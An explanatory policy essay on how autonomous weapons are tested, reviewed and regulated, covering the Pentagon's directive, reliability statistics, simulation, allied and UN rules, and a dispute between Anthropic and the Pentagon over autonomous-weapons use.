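The directive requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" and failures to fall to "acceptable levels", but it sets no pass mark. A senior official oversees how minimum reliability thresholds are set. In *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, points out that it required tests to "ensure" that a weapon works as expected, and calls the new wording softer. The new wording is also more realistic, because no number of tests can ensure success. But without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether an approved weapon fails once in 100 attacks or once in 10,000.

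The directive added the limit on area in 2023. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field a weapon with no limits on time and area, although the directive sets no maximum for either. Simple software can enforce these limits independently of the model that selects targets, much as a Simplex monitor stops a robot before it hits a wall. That makes the limits easier to verify than target selection. Enforcing the area limit still requires knowing where the weapon is, so testers need to check what happens when an enemy jams or fakes its navigation signals.

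The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required that if an uncrewed vehicle with a semi-autonomous weapon lost its communications link, the weapon would not select new targets by itself. The 2023 version drops this rule and only lists degraded communications as a possible cause of failure. The practical difference may be small, because a weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode and normally needs the extra review. But the old rule was easy to test, because testers could cut the link and check that the weapon did not attack any new targets.

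### Review by senior officials

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The first review covers the design and the test plans, and the second covers the test results, the operators' training and the final legal review. The weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially.

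Several kinds of weapons are exempt from this review but must still be tested. One exemption covers weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. Patriot would normally qualify when it defends a base. The exemption treats an aircraft as an object, but both friendly aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003 had people on board.

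The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Scharre notes that a single reviewing official can now request a waiver, whereas the 2012 version implied that all three had to request it. The 2012 version also did not allow the deputy secretary to waive the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that limit, although other paragraphs and directives still require a legal review.

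### Legal reviews and allied rules

A legal review determines whether the law of war would prohibit a weapon. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires such a review for every new weapon. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own rules.

A central question about an autonomous weapon is whether its users can direct it at military targets and keep it away from civilians. To answer it, lawyers need test results as well as design documents, because they have to know how often the software confuses an ambulance with a troop carrier, and at what distance and in what light. Poor testing therefore makes the legal review less reliable.

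The department has been speeding up some reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on weapons used against drones. Lawyers should finish their review within ten days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials will give interim approval if tests indicate a low or manageable risk. Delay is dangerous when drones are already attacking troops, and reusing good evidence is sensible. But it is hard to decide what counts as a material change, since retraining a neural network can alter its behavior without visibly changing the weapon.

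Like the US principles, NATO's 2021 principles for military AI call for well-defined uses and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. Neither set specifies an acceptable failure rate. Britain, a NATO member that has joined the 1977 protocol, also requires "context-appropriate" human involvement in weapons that select and attack targets.

### Why live tests are not enough

Suppose a missile must work correctly in at least 99% of attacks. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes 299 test firings without a failure, the same number of trials as for a robot. If each missile costs $1 million, which is a plausible price, the missiles alone cost $299 million. Twenty successful firings in a row would demonstrate a reliability of only 86% at the same confidence level.

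Even 99% reliability would be far too low for avoiding attacks on friendly forces. Over 30 days in 2003, Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,500 coalition flights. Demonstrating a lower rate would take about 61,000 friendly flights without a mistaken attack, more than the coalition made in that period. Testers could collect some of this evidence by running the software on ordinary air traffic with the launchers disconnected, but ordinary traffic doesn't include much jamming or many damaged aircraft.

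There are also too many combinations of conditions to test them all. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that weather, terrain, bystanders, enemy actions and other factors could easily produce billions to trillions of combinations. Testers can instead choose a small set of tests that covers every combination of settings for any two conditions. With 20 conditions that have two settings each, eight tests are enough, even though there are more than a million combinations in total. Those eight tests would expose any fault that two conditions together always cause, but they could miss a fault that requires three and would reveal little about how often an occasional fault occurs.

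An enemy also chooses the conditions a weapon will face, so the tests are not the random sample of those conditions that the zero-failure formula requires. If an enemy finds a decoy that the software mistakes for a target, they can use it every time, and a weapon that passed 299 tests may then fail in most attacks. Testers can include countermeasures, but only ones they know about or can invent.

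Missions also change. The guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for stationary targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. A person could adapt the technique as they went, but an autonomous weapon in a new role would need new evidence that it could adapt too.

Learned behavior also makes testing harder because nobody can list in advance everything a neural network will do. Some future systems may keep learning in service, so their test results would apply only to the system as it was when tested. In one of the guidebook's examples, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which could be a serious handicap on brown terrain.

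### Updates and old evidence

Software updates cause a similar problem in weapons that do not learn in service. The directive requires that engineers be able to reprogram weapons quickly, but it also requires new tests to confirm that an update has not damaged critical safety features. If each update needed 299 new firings, nobody could correct a weapon during a war. Slow updates can also lead to deaths, as the delayed correction at Dhahran showed.

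After engineers change a weapon's software, testers can rerun old tests automatically in simulation and repeat only a few live ones. This is reasonable if the change affects one isolated program. These tests provide weaker evidence after engineers retrain a neural network, because retraining can affect its behavior in any situation.

Department rules that took effect in September 2026 also cover code written by AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers must treat such code as unverified and a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. A reviewer can catch mistakes in ordinary code by reading it, but cannot read a neural network's millions of numerical weights in the same way.

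### What simulation and staged trials add

The guidebook recommends combining live, virtual and constructive tests because live firings are scarce. Live tests use real people and equipment, virtual tests put real people in simulators, and constructive tests simulate both. Testers might first run a missile's software against thousands of simulated targets. They could then use an aircraft to carry the real sensor past real vehicles without firing, and finish with a few live firings.

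Suppose an attack has three stages, classification, release and guidance, which fail independently with reliabilities *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃. The whole weapon's reliability *R* is their product. If each stage passes *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ tests, the chance of seeing no failures at all is:

$$r_1^{n_1}\, r_2^{n_2}\, r_3^{n_3} \;\le\; R^{\,n_{\min}}$$

Here *n*min is the smallest of the three numbers. If every stage passes at least 299 tests, the result supports 99% reliability for the whole weapon, just as 299 complete firings would. The stage with the fewest tests limits the reliability that the results can support. For example, if guidance can be tested only by firing, a million successful simulated classifications and 20 successful live firings support only 86% reliability for the whole weapon.

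The calculation also assumes that the stages work together as expected. Separate tests of the Patriot launcher and command post could both have passed without revealing the misunderstanding over "ready" that led to the second shootdown.

As with robots, testers have to check the simulator against reality for each kind of use. If it correctly predicts twenty live firings in clear desert air, that supports using it for similar conditions, but not for fog, a city or a new kind of jammer.

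### One flaw in every weapon

In a 2016 report on the risks of autonomous weapons, Scharre argued that identical weapons can all make the same mistake. Soldiers also make mistakes, but they differ from one another, and one soldier's mistake seldom leads many others to make it at once.

Testing identical autonomous weapons will not reveal a flaw they share unless the test includes the conditions that trigger it, however many weapons take part. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each have an independent 1% chance of making a serious mistake on any day. About ten will make one on a typical day. If 1,000 identical weapons share a flaw triggered only by conditions that arise on one day in 100, the average is also ten mistakes a day, but all 1,000 weapons fail on that one day and none fail on the other 99.

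The contrast is less sharp in practice, because people who share the same training can also share its faults, as Patriot's crews did. Identical software also has an advantage, because one correction can fix every weapon, but only after someone has found the flaw. Until a weapon has a long record, commanders can reduce the risk by activating only a few at a time and keeping a way to stop them all that does not rely on the same software.

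### The military case for autonomy

Supporters of autonomy argue that autonomous weapons should be compared with people and existing weapons, not with perfection. A tired crew with a minute to decide also makes mistakes. If a crew wrongly attacked 3% of the friendly vehicles it met and a machine wrongly attacked 1%, refusing to use the machine would lead to more deaths. The guidebook's test methods include human performance standards. A fair comparison would give people and machines the same scenes, time and information.

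The other main argument for AI-enabled weapons is that they can keep working when communications are lost. A former official of the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive argues in War on the Rocks that the war in Ukraine showed why such weapons are necessary, because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. This is a strong argument for letting a drone continue towards a target its operator has already chosen, but a weaker one for letting it choose a new target after it loses contact, which is much harder to test.

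US military targeting guidance approved in April 2026 states that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The guidance also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

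### Predictability and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is more concerned with whether users can foresee what a weapon will attack than with its average accuracy. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* explains that an autonomous weapon compares readings such as heat, shape and speed with a stored target profile. The person who activates it therefore may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A weapon that is right 99% of the time is still unpredictable if nobody can tell which situations will cause the errors.

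In 2021, the ICRC called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on use where civilians are present.

A strike in Ukraine illustrates why accurate target recognition is not enough. Outlook India summarizes a New York Times investigation of a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. Operators directed the drone to the gas station, where its software appears to have selected a target, probably propane tanks. If so, the software may have identified its intended type of target correctly, in which case a more accurate classifier would not have protected the people nearby.

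Critics of a broad ban reply that the usual definition of autonomous weapons covers ordinary systems that have existed for decades as well as new AI weapons. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) makes this point and also argues that some fears come from misunderstandings of the technology and of military operations. The ICRC's proposal partly avoids the first objection because it would restrict many such weapons instead of banning them all.

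Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In September 2026, they agreed on basic elements of a definition. A review conference scheduled for November 16 to 20 in Geneva was to consider whether existing law is sufficient or new restrictions are needed. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule. A shared definition would establish which weapons the rules cover, but governments would still have to agree on how reliable those weapons must be.

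### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. Liang describes the department's response in February and March as unprecedented coercion of a major US technology company.

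Anthropic argued that current frontier models are not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, but it did not argue that such weapons are always wrong. The department held that the law and its own policies, rather than the company selling a product, should determine how the military uses it.

The public evidence supports Anthropic's position on reliability for the models available at the time. When those models controlled robots, they made basic perception errors and struggled with small movements. But some of this evidence comes from Anthropic, and none comes from tests of a finished weapon. Later models control robots much better, so reliability needs to be tested again as models improve.

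Who should decide is a separate question. A supplier may know its model's weaknesses best, but it usually can't test the complete weapon. The department can, and its directive requires it to, which supports its claim that a contract restriction is unnecessary. But that argument depends on the quality of the testing, and the department can exempt a weapon from senior review or waive the review altogether.

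### Whether the department can do the testing

The Pentagon's operational test office oversees realistic tests of major weapons. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 46 people. Liang reports that the department's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Meanwhile, the department is adding to what needs testing. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous and robotic systems, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

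A small survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) suggests that monitoring after fielding may also be weak. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how officials on ten military AI projects responded. Six had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once in service. The Pentagon's Responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February. The survey results may not be typical, because the ten projects were among more than 300, some were at an early stage, and some were not weapons.

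A defense bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would write the directive's review process into law. It would require human supervision, a way to stop an attack and records of how a weapon selected its targets. It would also create a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The database could give testers evidence that a few hundred trials cannot, if units report their failures and record how often they used each weapon. Liang said it was uncertain whether the bill would become law. The House version leaves more of the details to the Pentagon.
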